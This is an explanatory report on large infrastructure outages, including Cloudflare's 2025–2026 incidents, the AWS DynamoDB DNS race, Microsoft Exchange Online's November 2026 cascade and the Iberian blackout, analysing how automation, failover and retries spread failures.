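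Many customers could not log in to change their settings during the outage, because the login page used another Cloudflare product that had failed. After Cloudflare sent out the good file, a backlog of logins and retries overloaded the login system until about 15:30, when engineers gave it more capacity. All services were back to normal at 17:06. A backlog had also made recovery harder for AT&T in 1990.

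### Where machine learning came in

Even the zero scores came from the software's failure to load the features, not from a wrong prediction by the model. Machine learning mattered because the model needed fresh data to keep up with bot operators' changing methods, so Cloudflare had built a system that quickly sent the results of one database query to every server.

Cloudflare handled new software much more carefully than configuration changes. It tried each release on its own employees' traffic, then on a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans. If something looked wrong, the system could automatically restore the old version. Configuration changes skipped these steps and reached 90% of servers within seconds, according to Cloudflare. But a bad configuration file can stop a server just as a bad program can. The servers also checked the file less strictly than customer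 data because it came from inside the company. After the outage, Cloudflare promised to check both equally strictly.

A fault could spread in a similar way if a telecom operator sent its learned controllers a new traffic forecast every few minutes. Even an accurate forecast could crash every base station if the file had the wrong format. An AI supplier that updates a model used by many operators could spread a fault even further.

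CrowdStrike's failure on 19 July 2024 was much larger. The security company sent Windows computers an update to the data its software uses to recognize attacks. The update called for a 21st input, but the software supplied only 20, and about 8.5 million computers crashed as a result, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Cloudflare had still been able to send its servers a good file, but many of the crashed Windows computers could not start properly and receive a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

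### Facebook's health check in 2021

Machines can also make the same harmful change without receiving a bad file. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared from the internet for more than five hours on 4 October 2021, partly because a safety rule, which was ordinary automation rather than AI, worked as designed.

The outage began when a maintenance command disconnected Facebook's backbone, the private network between its data centres. A tool that should have blocked the command had a bug and let it through. Facebook declined to give Communications of the ACM further details about the tool.

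Facebook's name servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into internet addresses, ran at many sites. Each site regularly checked whether it could reach the data centres, and if it could not, it withdrew its BGP routes so that users would go to another site. This is sensible when only one site has a bad connection. When the backbone went down, every site failed the check and withdrew its routes, although the name servers still worked.

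In *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, Cloudflare engineers Martinho and Strickx reported a burst of routing changes at about 15:40 UTC. The name facebook.com stopped working about ten minutes later and returned at 21:20. In the meantime, people kept reloading pages and apps kept retrying, so the services that look up names for internet users received 30 times their usual number of queries. Cloudflare's lookup service coped, but Martinho and Strickx warned that the extra load could slow other websites.

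The rule could not distinguish a fault at one site from a fault at all of them. A site that has lost its connection to the backbone may also be unable to contact the others, so the engineers might have needed to choose a few sites that would never withdraw their routes. This would not have restored Facebook, because the data centres were still unreachable. But the name servers could have kept answering, which would probably have reduced the surge in queries.

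A mobile network would have the same weakness if each base station switched itself off after losing contact with the core, so that its phones would connect to a neighbouring station. This rule helps when one station has a broken cable, but if the core fails, every station in the country switches itself off, and phones lose even the services that a station could have provided without the core.

### The second Cloudflare outage

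Cloudflare had not finished changing how it sent out configuration when it caused another outage on 5 December 2025. The outage affected about 28% of its web traffic for 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare (2025). The fault was again in ordinary software.

Engineers were gradually increasing how much of each request Cloudflare's firewall could inspect, to protect customers from a serious security flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger amount, so they turned it off with a kill switch, which sent the instruction to every server within seconds.

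Nobody had used the kill switch on this type of rule before. It skipped the rule correctly, but a later step needed the rule's result and failed when there was none. The bug had been in the code for years. Staff had followed the standard procedure, and the switch had helped them in earlier incidents. Regulators such as the Bank of England are considering kill switches for faulty AI, and this outage suggests that they should require tests on every kind of system a switch can stop.

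Only the older version of the traffic software failed in December. The newer version, written in a different programming language, did not have the bug. Like AT&T's failure, this supports using varied software. But in November the same oversized file caused problems in both versions, so variety gave much less protection when the shared data was wrong.

### Staged configuration in 2026

On 1 May, Cloudflare announced in *Code Orange* (2026) that it had completed its repairs. A new system called Snapstone packages a configuration change, releases it gradually and restores the old version if the servers' health gets worse. A server that can't read a new file keeps using the last good one or, if it has none, lets traffic through without a bot score. Cloudflare also set up backup access to 18 essential internal services and rehearsed an emergency with more than 200 staff. AI reviewers now check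 the company's code against a rulebook that bans the instruction that crashed the software in November.

Cloudflare says the November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. This is plausible, because the file caused errors almost as soon as servers loaded it. A fault that took days to appear could still pass every stage. The company also says its internal changes no longer reach the network instantly "in most cases", so some may still do so.

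The repair work caused the outage of 20 February 2026. Cloudflare was automating the removal of customers' address blocks, a risky manual job. As Hochstein (2026) observed in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, the company was trying to reduce risk when it ran into a bug in the new automation. The automated task should have fetched only the blocks due for removal, but its request left a value empty, so it received a list of all the blocks and began deleting them.

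In 50 minutes the task withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. At that rate it would have withdrawn them all in a little over three hours. After an engineer stopped the task, repairs took more than four hours, partly because the task had also deleted the settings for about 300 blocks. Cloudflare had tested the steps that a customer would follow, but not what would happen if the task made changes on its own. Operators could leave the same gap in their testing if they give AI agents tools tested only with human users.

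Cloudflare planned to add a circuit breaker, which halts changes that withdraw address blocks too quickly or too widely. It works whatever the cause of the faulty change, so it could stop a bug that nobody foresaw. At Facebook, though, each site withdrew only its own routes, so a breaker would have had to count withdrawals across all sites to detect the problem.

### The case for fast updates

Slow updates can do harm too. Attackers often exploit a new flaw soon after it becomes public, and in December Cloudflare was hurrying to protect its customers from one. The fast path also helped end that month's outage. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was back by 09:12. Pope argues in *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence* that attackers can adapt continuously while most defences change only with each planned release. Cloudflare therefore began retraining its bot model continuously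 in August 2026, and now sends out new versions automatically.

But fast updates don't have to be instant. Cloudflare itself concluded that near-instant global changes are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". Pope says the new system can recognize a technique in the same week it appears, and on that timescale a half-hour rollout would matter little. The same delay would make an update useless against a flood of traffic that lasts ten minutes. An operator could send an urgent rule immediately to the sites under attack and more slowly to the rest.

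Frequent updates are also harder to release in stages. If a new file is ready every five minutes and each takes half an hour to spread, six versions will be spreading at once, and engineers will have to work out which one caused a fault. Cloudflare already manages overlapping releases of the system that runs customers' programs, with more than 50 in one week, but a file every five minutes would mean 2,016 a week.

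Cloudflare tests each new version of its bot model in "shadow mode", where it scores live traffic without affecting visitors. Cloudflare does not release a version that would treat real people worse. This guards against inaccurate scoring, which did not cause the November outage. Shadow mode would prevent another crash only if the new version could fail without bringing down the server it runs on. Keeping the last good file protects against a crash more directly, though the list of features would be slightly out of date.

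Letting traffic through when the detector fails is also risky, because an attacker who can make the detector fail can get past it. An online shop may prefer an hour of bot traffic to an hour of lost sales, while a bank may prefer to close its login page. After the December outage, Cloudflare said that some services would probably let customers choose whether to let traffic through or block it.

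## Two automated workers in conflict: Amazon Web Services in October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies, including banks, phone operators and streaming services. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a failure in its largest region, a cluster of data centres in northern Virginia, disrupted thousands of websites and apps. The cause was an ordinary automated program that did not use AI. Two copies of it, which AWS ran as backups for each other, had together erased the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service.

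### How AWS kept DynamoDB's addresses

Before a program can use DynamoDB, it must look up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns a numerical address. In each region, hundreds of load balancers, which spread requests over many servers, share this name. Their capacity changes constantly, so AWS automated updates to the DNS records.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a two-part system. A planner monitored the load balancers and regularly wrote a plan that listed them and how much traffic each should receive. Three workers, which AWS calls DNS Enactors, then entered the plan in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Each worker ran in a separate group of data centres, so the loss of one group would not stop the updates.

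Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, gave more details in a December 2025 talk, transcribed by software in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Each plan became its own set of records, and a pointer under DynamoDB's public name led to the set in use. To change plans, a worker built a new set and moved the pointer to it. The worker then deleted sets much older than the new one, because AWS did not want to run out of records.

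All three workers did the same job. They took turns by using a lock, a record that only one of them could hold at a time. DynamoDB had several public names, each with its own lock. A worker that failed to get a lock waited and tried again. Other AWS teams keep such locks in DynamoDB, but these workers had to function when DynamoDB was down, so they kept theirs in Route 53.

### The race, step by step

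In a race condition, the result depends on the order in which several operations happen to finish. Here, one worker was applying an old plan while another was deleting it. The plan numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Step | First worker | Second worker | DynamoDB's main name leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 110 is newer than the current plan and starts applying it | Waits its turn | Plan 109 |
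| 2 | Repeatedly fails to get a lock | Applies plan 145 to every name | Plan 145 |
| 3 | Gets the lock and applies plan 110 | Starts deleting very old plans | Plan 110 |
| 4 | Has finished with this name | Deletes plan 110 | Nothing |

The first worker checked its plan's age only once, before it started, so the check was out of date by the time the worker reached the main name. The engineers had known that a worker might sometimes apply a slightly old plan, which did no harm because the next update would replace it. They had not expected a worker to apply a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it.

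Belter and Głąbowski warned of the same problem in radio networks. If the first worker had rechecked the plan's age as it made the change, it could have rejected plan 110. A clean-up process that never deleted the plan in use would also have prevented the outage. AI agents could be more exposed to this kind of race than simple programs, because a language model may take seconds or minutes to choose an action, which leaves more time for conditions to change.

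### Why three workers could not repair one record

The record became empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. The next update should have soon filled it again, but none of the three workers could complete an update. Each update also saved the plan then in use so that engineers could return to it. Route 53 treated the two changes as a single transaction, so either both succeeded or both failed. The plan in use no longer existed, and the workers' code could not handle that, so every update failed.

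Computer Enhance's *DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!* argues that this second defect was the real root cause. If someone had accidentally deleted the same record by hand, the workers would have stopped in the same way, even without a race. The article also criticizes the code for requiring the old plan to exist, when it could have saved a pointer to a missing plan and carried on. This criticism is persuasive because Howard himself said that AWS would have recovered very quickly if the workers had kept running. The second defect therefore explains why an outage that began with the race lasted for hours.

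Having three workers protected AWS if one crashed, but all three ran the same code, so none could handle the missing plan (a common-mode fault). All three also depended on no worker falling very far behind.

Adding more workers could have made the race more likely. If three workers always try for a lock at the same moment and each has an equal chance of getting it, the chance that a particular one loses ten times in a row is (2 ÷ 3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. With six workers, it is (5 ÷ 6)¹⁰, or about 16%. The real workers did not always compete, so long losing streaks were much rarer, but each extra worker would still have added competition for the lock.

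Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that every mechanism involved was meant to make the system more reliable. The multiple workers, the locks, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing transactions and the saved plans each guarded against a different failure, and the outage came from how they interacted.

Testing the design before launch would probably not have helped either. After the outage, engineers built a formal model, a mathematical description that lets software check every state a system can reach. Using it, they found that the original design was correct and that later code changes had introduced the race. Amazon Q, AWS's AI assistant, helped build the model and compare it with the code, although some of the differences it found were only simplifications in the model. It also searched the logs for the start of the failure but picked out an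 effect instead of the cause. An operator that certifies an autonomous network only once could miss a fault introduced by a later update.

### How engineers found the fault

Engineers first investigated the wrong problem. Gergely, who interviewed Gavin McCullagh, one of the engineers on the call, reports in *How AWS deals with a major outage* (2025) that a separate network fault had begun in the same minute and that an automated diagnosis suggested it was to blame. The mistake was easy to make, and ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) also treats the lost network traffic as the first symptom of the outage. A similar coincidence misled Cloudflare's staff a month later.

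One alarm pointed directly to the cause, but hundreds of others were going off, and the team took 15 minutes to find it. AWS had identified the DNS records as the source by 12:38 a.m. The plans had long random identifiers instead of readable names, which slowed the tired engineers trying to work out what had happened.

Many of the repair tools relied on the workers that had failed, and the team had never had to overwrite these records by hand. At 1:15 a.m. engineers forced the correct addresses into AWS's internal network, which restored some of the services needed for further repairs. To fix the public records, they stopped the automation so it could not interfere, then replaced the broken pointer with one to a saved plan. They finished at 2:25 a.m., but some customers could not connect until 2:40 because their DNS servers had stored the empty answer.

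The Register suggested that AWS had lost too many experienced staff. Gergely disagrees, noting that five of the engineers who originally built the automated workers joined the call that night. Although this comes from an AWS employee's account, it makes a lack of expertise a less likely explanation.

### How the failure spread

DynamoDB was down for less than three hours, but many AWS services stored information in it or depended on services that did. The table shows how long the main problems lasted, according to AWS.

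| What failed | Start | Recovery | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections to DynamoDB | 11:48 p.m. | 2:40 a.m. | 2 h 52 min |
| Control of physical servers | 11:48 p.m. | 5:28 a.m. | 5 h 40 min |
| Network settings for new servers | 6:21 a.m. | 10:36 a.m. | 4 h 15 min |
| Normal launches of new servers | 11:48 p.m. | 1:50 p.m. | 14 h 2 min |
| Load balancers | 5:30 a.m. | 2:09 p.m. | 8 h 39 min |

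Some services failed immediately because they could not reach DynamoDB. Many customers, including some in other regions, could not log in to manage their systems. The support centre switched to another region as designed. Its designers had also prepared for the program that supplied account information to return no answer, but they had not prepared for it to return invalid answers. When it did, the centre locked out legitimate customers.

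A slower problem was developing in EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. Its management software checks each physical server every few minutes and holds a lease on it, which is a temporary record that the software controls that server. The checks needed DynamoDB, so they failed and the leases gradually expired. Virtual servers that were already running kept working, but EC2 could not start new ones on a physical server without a lease.

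When DynamoDB returned, the management software tried to renew all the leases. There were so many that renewals timed out before finishing, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this metastable failure. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting new work and restarting some of the management machines, which cleared their queues. Every server had a lease again by 5:28 a.m.

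EC2 could now start virtual servers, but each one needed network settings before it could communicate. The system that sends out these settings had a backlog from overnight, and its delays grew from 6:21 a.m., so new servers were starting without a working network connection.

These servers then disrupted the health checks. AWS's load balancers rely on a separate system that tests them and the servers behind them, and removes any that fail. This system put new servers into use before their network settings had arrived, so some tests failed even though the equipment was healthy. When a later test succeeded, the system put the equipment back, and the cycle repeated.

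This became a feedback loop. The constant changes overloaded the testing system and delayed its tests, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took whole groups of load balancers out of service. Customers got errors if the remaining load balancers could not carry the load. Engineers turned off the automatic failover at 9:36 a.m., and the healthy equipment returned to service. Health checks had also removed working equipment at Facebook in 2021, but in that case the connection they tested was actually broken.

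The false results also disrupted Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs on demand. From 7:04 a.m., failed health checks caused AWS's automation to shut down some of Lambda's servers while EC2 could not reliably start replacements. Call centres that used Amazon Connect began having a second round of problems at the same time, and callers heard busy tones or silence.

The last repairs, to the data-analysis service Redshift, took until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than a day after the outage began. Redshift automatically replaces servers whose credentials have expired, and it had begun doing so when it could not yet start new ones, which left some customers' systems unusable. Most services had recovered much earlier. AWS says the outage ended at 2:20 p.m. on 20 October, about 14½ hours after it began. ThousandEyes puts its length at over 15 hours and notes that AWS declared all services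 normal at 3:01 p.m.

### Which outside services failed

Many companies around the world run their services from northern Virginia, even though AWS has other regions. Doug Madory of the network-monitoring company Kentik said the region handles far more data than AWS's other American hubs (Riddle and O'Brien, 2025, *‘The reality is it’s all very concentrated’*). Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, although updates to and from Virginia were delayed.

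Snapchat, Signal, Duolingo, Fortnite, Hulu and Disney+ were among the services with problems, according to DW's *Outage at Amazon cloud service unit causes major disruption* (2025). Coinbase and Robinhood blamed AWS for failures of their trading apps. The Sun (Malaysia)'s *AWS outage disrupts Snapchat, Reddit and global services* also lists Lloyds Bank, Bank of Scotland, the British tax authority's website, and the phone companies Vodafone and BT. Much of the evidence about services outside Amazon comes from Downdetector, a website that collects user complaints. Complaints about a phone company do not prove that its network failed, since people may blame it when an app stops working.

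Broadband Breakfast's *Amazon Cloud Outage Takes Down Many Online Services Around the World* puts Downdetector's total at more than 11 million reports about over 2,500 companies, while TechRadar's *Downtime caused historic issues in 2025* (2025) gives a year-end figure of more than 17 million. The later figure probably covers more of the outage, but neither is a count of people affected. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites an estimate by Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, that US companies lost $500 million to $650 million.

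### What AWS changed

AWS used the same planner and workers in every region, so the race could have happened in any of them. By 5:38 a.m. on 20 October, engineers had turned off the automation worldwide, before they knew exactly what had gone wrong. The other regions kept working on their existing records. AWS could not add capacity automatically while the automation was off, but it normally plans such additions weeks or months ahead. Pausing the controllers while leaving traffic running worked in these regions because their records were good when the automation stopped. In Virginia, where the record was already empty, a pause alone would have left it empty.

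Engineers had fixed and tested the code by 22 October, and the automation was running again in every region by 28 October, Howard said. AWS also promised extra protection against incorrect plans, tests of how the server-management software recovers, and limits on new work when queues grow long. It also promised to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed health checks, a safeguard similar to the circuit breaker that Cloudflare planned.

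Howard said AWS had already begun a larger change, dividing DynamoDB into separate cells, each with its own customers and DNS management, so that one bad update cannot disconnect a whole region. AWS cannot finish until customers update their software.

AWS also considered making fewer plans. Most plans covered routine changes that could have waited for hours, and Howard said that the race would never have appeared if the planner had produced fewer. Routine changes could go through a slow, careful process, with a fast one kept for emergencies. But engineers would then rarely use the fast process, and might discover a fault in it only during an emergency, as Cloudflare did with its kill switch that December. AWS's existing system was at least in constant use, because every update went through it.

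## Failover that spread an outage: Microsoft Exchange Online in November 2026

Exchange Online is the email service in Microsoft 365, the office software that many businesses, governments, schools and hospitals rent from Microsoft. On 12 and 13 November 2026, most people trying to use it could not open their mailboxes for the better part of a day. Some of its servers had locked up under heavy load, and Microsoft's automation moved their traffic to healthy servers, which then locked up too. The automation was ordinary failover, not AI, although some people suspected AI of causing that week's run of outages.

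Within about an hour, people in 74 countries and territories had reported problems to Downdetector, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Says More Than 80% of Gateway Servers Went Unresponsive* (2026). Microsoft's preliminary report gave no count of the people affected. The company has said that more than 430 million people use Microsoft 365 apps, but that figure includes people who had no trouble that day.

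### One defect and three ordinary conditions

Connections to Exchange Online pass through servers that Microsoft calls a networking gateway. In July 2026 Microsoft began installing a software fix made specially for these servers. A defect in the fix caused lock contention, in which processor cores spend their time waiting for one another to release locks. A lock lets only one core at a time use a piece of shared data.

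The lock can cause more trouble on a larger server. In an invented example, each request holds the lock for 20 microseconds, so a server can handle at most 50,000 requests a second, however many cores it has. A server with 16 cores that each process 2,000 requests a second handles only 32,000, so it never reaches the limit. A server with 64 such cores appears able to handle 128,000, so the automation may send it far more than 50,000, and requests pile up.

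Microsoft's load tests had run different traffic on less powerful servers with fewer cores, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). The tests therefore missed the defect, and the fix ran without trouble for more than three months.

At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, automation moved the traffic of Microsoft Teams, a chat and meeting service, onto the gateway that Exchange used. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was also out of service. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who explained the outage publicly, said the missing capacity "had no impact on its own", according to ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026). North American traffic was reaching its daily peak about 15 hours after the Teams move.

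Suppose a gateway has 100 servers. Each should be able to carry 100 units of traffic, but the defect makes it lock up above 70. These numbers are also invented.

| Situation at the daily peak | Servers working | Total load | Load on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange alone | 100 | 5,000 | 50.0 |
| Exchange, with 14 servers out of service | 86 | 5,000 | 58.1 |
| Exchange and Teams | 100 | 6,000 | 60.0 |
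| Exchange and Teams, with 14 servers out | 86 | 6,000 | 69.8 |

Only the last situation is dangerous. If one more server fails, each remaining server has to carry 70.6 units, and the same kind of cascade begins as in the ten-server example. Without the defect, the gateway could have lost another 26 servers. Engineers who calculated their spare capacity from the figure of 100 would have thought they had plenty.

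Microsoft's explanation of the cause changed during its investigation. It first blamed the defect, the Teams traffic and the missing capacity, which it attributed to an unrelated problem the day before. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), published on 20 November, names a single defect as the cause. It lists planned maintenance, the Teams traffic and the North American peak as the conditions that exposed the defect, and describes this combination as normally harmless. The later account is probably more reliable, and it makes the outage look less like bad luck, because all three conditions were part of ordinary operation.

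### How the failure crossed the world

Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) traces the collapse using data from outside Microsoft, which the monitoring company Kentik gathers from broadband providers. Exchange traffic fell first in Santiago and Chicago, at 17:33 and 17:34 UTC. Eight minutes later it had also collapsed across most of Canada and the United States. By 17:52 the failure had reached India, Brazil and London, and it then spread to Mexico, the American west coast and Singapore.

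Thirty-two locations went offline. By 17:49, 14 minutes after Infoblox says the outage began, traffic at half of them had fallen below 50% of normal. An hour into the outage, total Exchange traffic was down 84%. Microsoft gives a similar figure for the gateway's servers, more than 80% of which were not responding at the worst point.

When a server stopped responding, the automation did its usual job and sent that server's traffic to the ones still working. Lamanna acknowledged that this made the same failure more likely on the remaining servers. In *Microsoft 365 Outage* (Millward, 2026), Kelly Yeh, who runs a company that sells Microsoft services, complained that failover should have protected customers. It would have if the first servers had failed for a reason the others didn't share, such as a broken power supply. But all the servers had the same defect, so each transfer moved the load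 that had disabled one server onto another that it could also disable.

Microsoft divides its network into partitions to keep a failure in one region from reaching others. Lamanna said the partitions "did not stop the cascading failure", but the preliminary report did not explain why. It was nearly midnight in India and almost two in the morning in Singapore when their traffic fell, so local demand is unlikely to have overloaded servers there. Traffic redirected from busier regions is a more likely cause, although a component shared by all the partitions could also explain the failure.

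Sending traffic to distant regions is often sensible, because servers in Asia have capacity to spare while Americans are at work, but it can also spread an overload. If the partitions had been sealed, North America might have lost its email while Asia kept working. An AI controller meant to answer as many requests as possible would probably also have moved the traffic, since each transfer looked reasonable by itself. To do better, it would have had to detect that servers kept failing shortly after receiving transferred traffic, and reject some requests instead of moving them again.

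### Why the overload outlasted the peak

The collapse became a metastable failure, like AT&T's in 1990. A metastable failure continues after its original cause is gone, whereas an ordinary overload ends when its cause does (Haeberlen, 2025, *Modeling Metastability*). Retries often supply the load that keeps the failure going. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Charapko and colleagues, 2021) sets out a general framework for such failures, based on years of operating very large systems.

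Bronson and colleagues note that the root cause is often a feature meant to make the system more efficient or reliable. The Microsoft outage involved two such features. Failover spread the load to more servers, and email programs that got no answer kept trying to connect.

Kentik's data show that responses from Exchange fell to about 73% below their expected level within an hour. Connection attempts rose to as much as 68% above their expected level as Outlook programs and phones kept retrying. At that peak, there were about six times as many attempts per response as usual (1.68 ÷ 0.27).

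Retries alone don't keep a system down. Suppose a server gets 80 new requests a minute and can answer 100, and each request that fails is worth up to three attempts in all. If a share *f* of attempts fail, the server receives

80 × (1 + *f* + *f*²)

attempts a minute. During a complete interruption *f* is 1, so the server receives 240. The table shows what happens when it comes back, for two ways of handling the excess.

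| Minute | Attempts, if the server answers 100 and rejects the rest | Attempts, if the server locks up above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 240 |
| 1 | 154 | 240 |
| 2 | 118 | 240 |
| 3 | 94 | 240 |
| 4 | 80 | 240 |

The first server clears the excess requests in four minutes. The second answers no requests, so every request is retried and the server stays overloaded. Even if new requests fall by half, to 40 a minute, it still receives 120 attempts a minute. It can recover without intervention only if new requests fall to about 33 a minute. In the actual outage, attempts never tripled, perhaps because email programs wait between tries, but Microsoft's servers did behave like the second one.

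This may be why the outage outlasted the heavy traffic that set it off. The American peak passed and attempts eased overnight, yet responses stayed low until about 11:20 UTC on 13 November. Retries were not the only thing keeping Exchange down, however, because the defect was still present and lowered the load at which servers locked up.

Metastable failures also happen outside the largest companies. For *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues looked for them in public incident reports from organizations of many sizes. Brooker (2021) welcomed the work by Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and other fields already knew the problem well.

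Methods for predicting metastable failures are newer. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory with simulations to work out when a service is vulnerable to them. Such a model needs an accurate estimate of how much load a server can handle, and tests on small servers would have given Microsoft the wrong figure.

### Bringing the servers back

Restarting the servers did not help at first because, Lamanna said, they "were immediately overwhelmed by waiting traffic and became unresponsive again". Microsoft admitted that it had not designed its automated recovery for a failure this broad. Its usual tools for undoing a change were of little use because the faulty code was months old. At AT&T, engineers could go back to software they had replaced a month before, but only after reducing the load.

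At 07:20 UTC on 13 November, engineers began rolling back the affected code. They brought servers back in batches, first in Asia-Pacific and then in Europe, according to Office Watch. The batches were large, some with more than half of a region's servers. Kentik's data show service returning in waves from about 11:20, when connection attempts jumped again as waiting programs reconnected. Webmail was working normally worldwide by 14:17.

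A staged rollout usually starts with a small group of servers, but here a small first group might have been overloaded even with perfect code. If a region has 4,000 units of waiting traffic and each repaired server can carry 100, ten restarted servers would get 400 units each and fail, while fifty would get 80 each and keep running. The large batches also carried less risk than usual because most of the servers were already down. Another option is to admit only part of the waiting traffic, as AWS did when it limited new work in 2025. A mobile operator would have the same choice if its core restarted while millions of phones were trying to register.

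Other email providers add to the retries. When someone writes from Gmail, for example, Gmail's server accepts the message and keeps trying to deliver it. As Doug Jacobson explains in Fortune's *Microsoft’s Outlook outage didn’t end when it was fixed* (2026), messages keep piling up around the world during an outage, and the backlog can take hours or days to clear. By contrast, people locked out of most other cloud services can't add new work.

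Some messages never reached their recipients, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). Office Watch had told its readers on 16 November that Microsoft had allowed extra time for delivery, so no email had been lost, but the final report corrected this.

### Eighteen hours or twenty-four

Published accounts disagree by about six hours on how long the outage lasted.

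| Account | Start, 12 November (UTC) | End, 13 November (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 16:20 | 16:10 | 23 h 50 min |
| Kentik's data | 17:35 | about 11:20 | about 17 h 45 min |
| Redmond's own organization | 16:20 | about 10:00 | about 17 h 40 min |

Microsoft and Kentik measured different periods. Microsoft measured from the first effect on users to the end of the last, and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) notes that access was at times only partial or intermittent. Kentik measured from the collapse in traffic to the start of its recovery. Microsoft's period began 75 minutes earlier, probably while requests built up and the first servers failed, before the cascade reached whole cities. It ended almost five hours later because it included the recovery of the remaining regions.

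Recovery times varied between customers. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, says that email began to reach his organization at about 10:00, before Kentik's data showed a general recovery. Microsoft kept the incident open until 04:15 UTC on 14 November while it cleared delayed messages. It is fair to say that most users went about 18 hours without email and that the service as a whole was disrupted for almost 24 hours.

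### Why Teams and SharePoint escaped

Microsoft runs two gateway systems so that one can take over from the other. Teams had moved onto one of them about 15 hours before the outage, which helped overload it. Teams, the file services OneDrive and SharePoint, and the Office apps then moved off the failing gateway. In Kentik's data, Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive followed their normal daily patterns while Exchange collapsed.

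Microsoft said Exchange could not move to the other gateway "for scale reasons". Exchange had too much traffic for that gateway to absorb, so the backup protected the smaller services but not the largest one. Forcing Exchange onto it could have made the outage worse, since the second gateway might also have failed and taken Teams down with it.

Microsoft's final report also lists Teams, SharePoint, OneDrive and its AI assistant Copilot among the affected services, because some of their features depend on Exchange. Most people could still chat and hold meetings, though, so many organizations had another way to communicate.

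### The argument over AI

The FAA's ground stop came one day after Exchange failed, and other large systems broke down in the same week. Nandlall (2026), in *Eight outages in six days*, asked whether the cause was a coordinated attack, faster changes to software, or a weakness overlooked for years. On 17 November, Fortune ran a headline saying the White House was "starting to admit" that rogue AI was attacking bank accounts and airline tickets. The next day it reported a warning of a "vulnpocalypse" from the cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth, and in another headline it blamed "flawed patches" for failures at banks and airlines.

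Microsoft said on 13 November that AI agents were not responsible and that nobody had hacked it, according to ABC News. Officials blamed old technology for the ground stop.

The published causes of the Exchange outage do not support the idea of an attack by AI or anyone else. A defect, a transfer of Teams traffic, planned maintenance and a busy hour are enough to explain the collapse, and Kentik's data, collected outside Microsoft, match that explanation. The defect existed only in the configuration that Exchange used, not in standard Windows, so it could not have spread to an airline or a bank.

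AI could contribute to outages indirectly through hurried patches. If AI tools find security flaws faster, companies have to repair them faster and may test the repairs less. The Exchange defect did arrive in a fix, but Microsoft's explanations do not indicate that the fix was urgent. Microsoft began installing it in July, so it was not an emergency patch from the week of the outages. Microsoft says it missed the defect because its test servers were too small. Haste could explain that choice of servers, but so could the cost of larger ones.

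Microsoft's denial also leaves open the possibility that AI helped write the defective code, because it concerns only AI agents that might have moved traffic or changed settings. The final report's summary describes what the code did, but not how Microsoft wrote it. An AI tool could have introduced the lock contention, but so could a programmer, since this kind of mistake is old and common.

Several failures in one week are weaker evidence of a common cause than they seem. If major outages happen independently at an average of one a week (a guess), the chance of four or more in a given six-day period is only about 1%. But a year contains about 61 such periods, so the chance that at least one of them has four or more is about 50%. Eight major outages in six days would be far harder to attribute to chance at that rate, but a list of eight may include smaller failures, and reporters look harder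 for failures after a big one. Better evidence of a common cause would be the same patch, supplier or AI tool appearing in several incident reports. The published explanations for Exchange and for the ground stop share no such element.

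## When power and telecom fail together: the Iberian blackout of April 2025

Base stations, routers and data centres all need electricity, and grid operators need communications to coordinate repairs. On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in about half a minute, and phone and internet service faded over the following hours as batteries ran out. Automatic protection equipment, which followed fixed settings and used no AI, spread the blackout by disconnecting one group of power plants after another.

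### How high voltage brought down the grid

The Iberian blackout began with too much voltage, whereas many blackouts begin with a shortage of power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as the first blackout in Europe caused by excessive voltage. The panel's 49 members came from grid operators and regulators.

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which does no useful work but flows back and forth between equipment and the fields around power lines. A surplus of it raises the voltage. A long line both produces and consumes reactive power, and the net amount it adds to the grid is roughly

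*Q* = *BV*² − *XI*²,

where *V* is the voltage, *I* is the current, and *B* and *X* are constants of the line. If the current halves, the line consumes only a quarter as much reactive power but produces as much as before. A lightly loaded line therefore pushes the voltage up, and the higher voltage makes it produce still more.

In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage oscillated twice on the European grid, from 12:03 to 12:07 and from 12:19 to 12:21 Spanish time. S&P Global reports that operators calmed the oscillations by reducing the flow from Spain to France, changing how a direct-current link operated and connecting more lines in southern Spain. These measures also left lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Operators had already disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power, because voltage had dropped during the oscillations.

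| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in Granada | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants disconnect in Badajoz | 727 MW |
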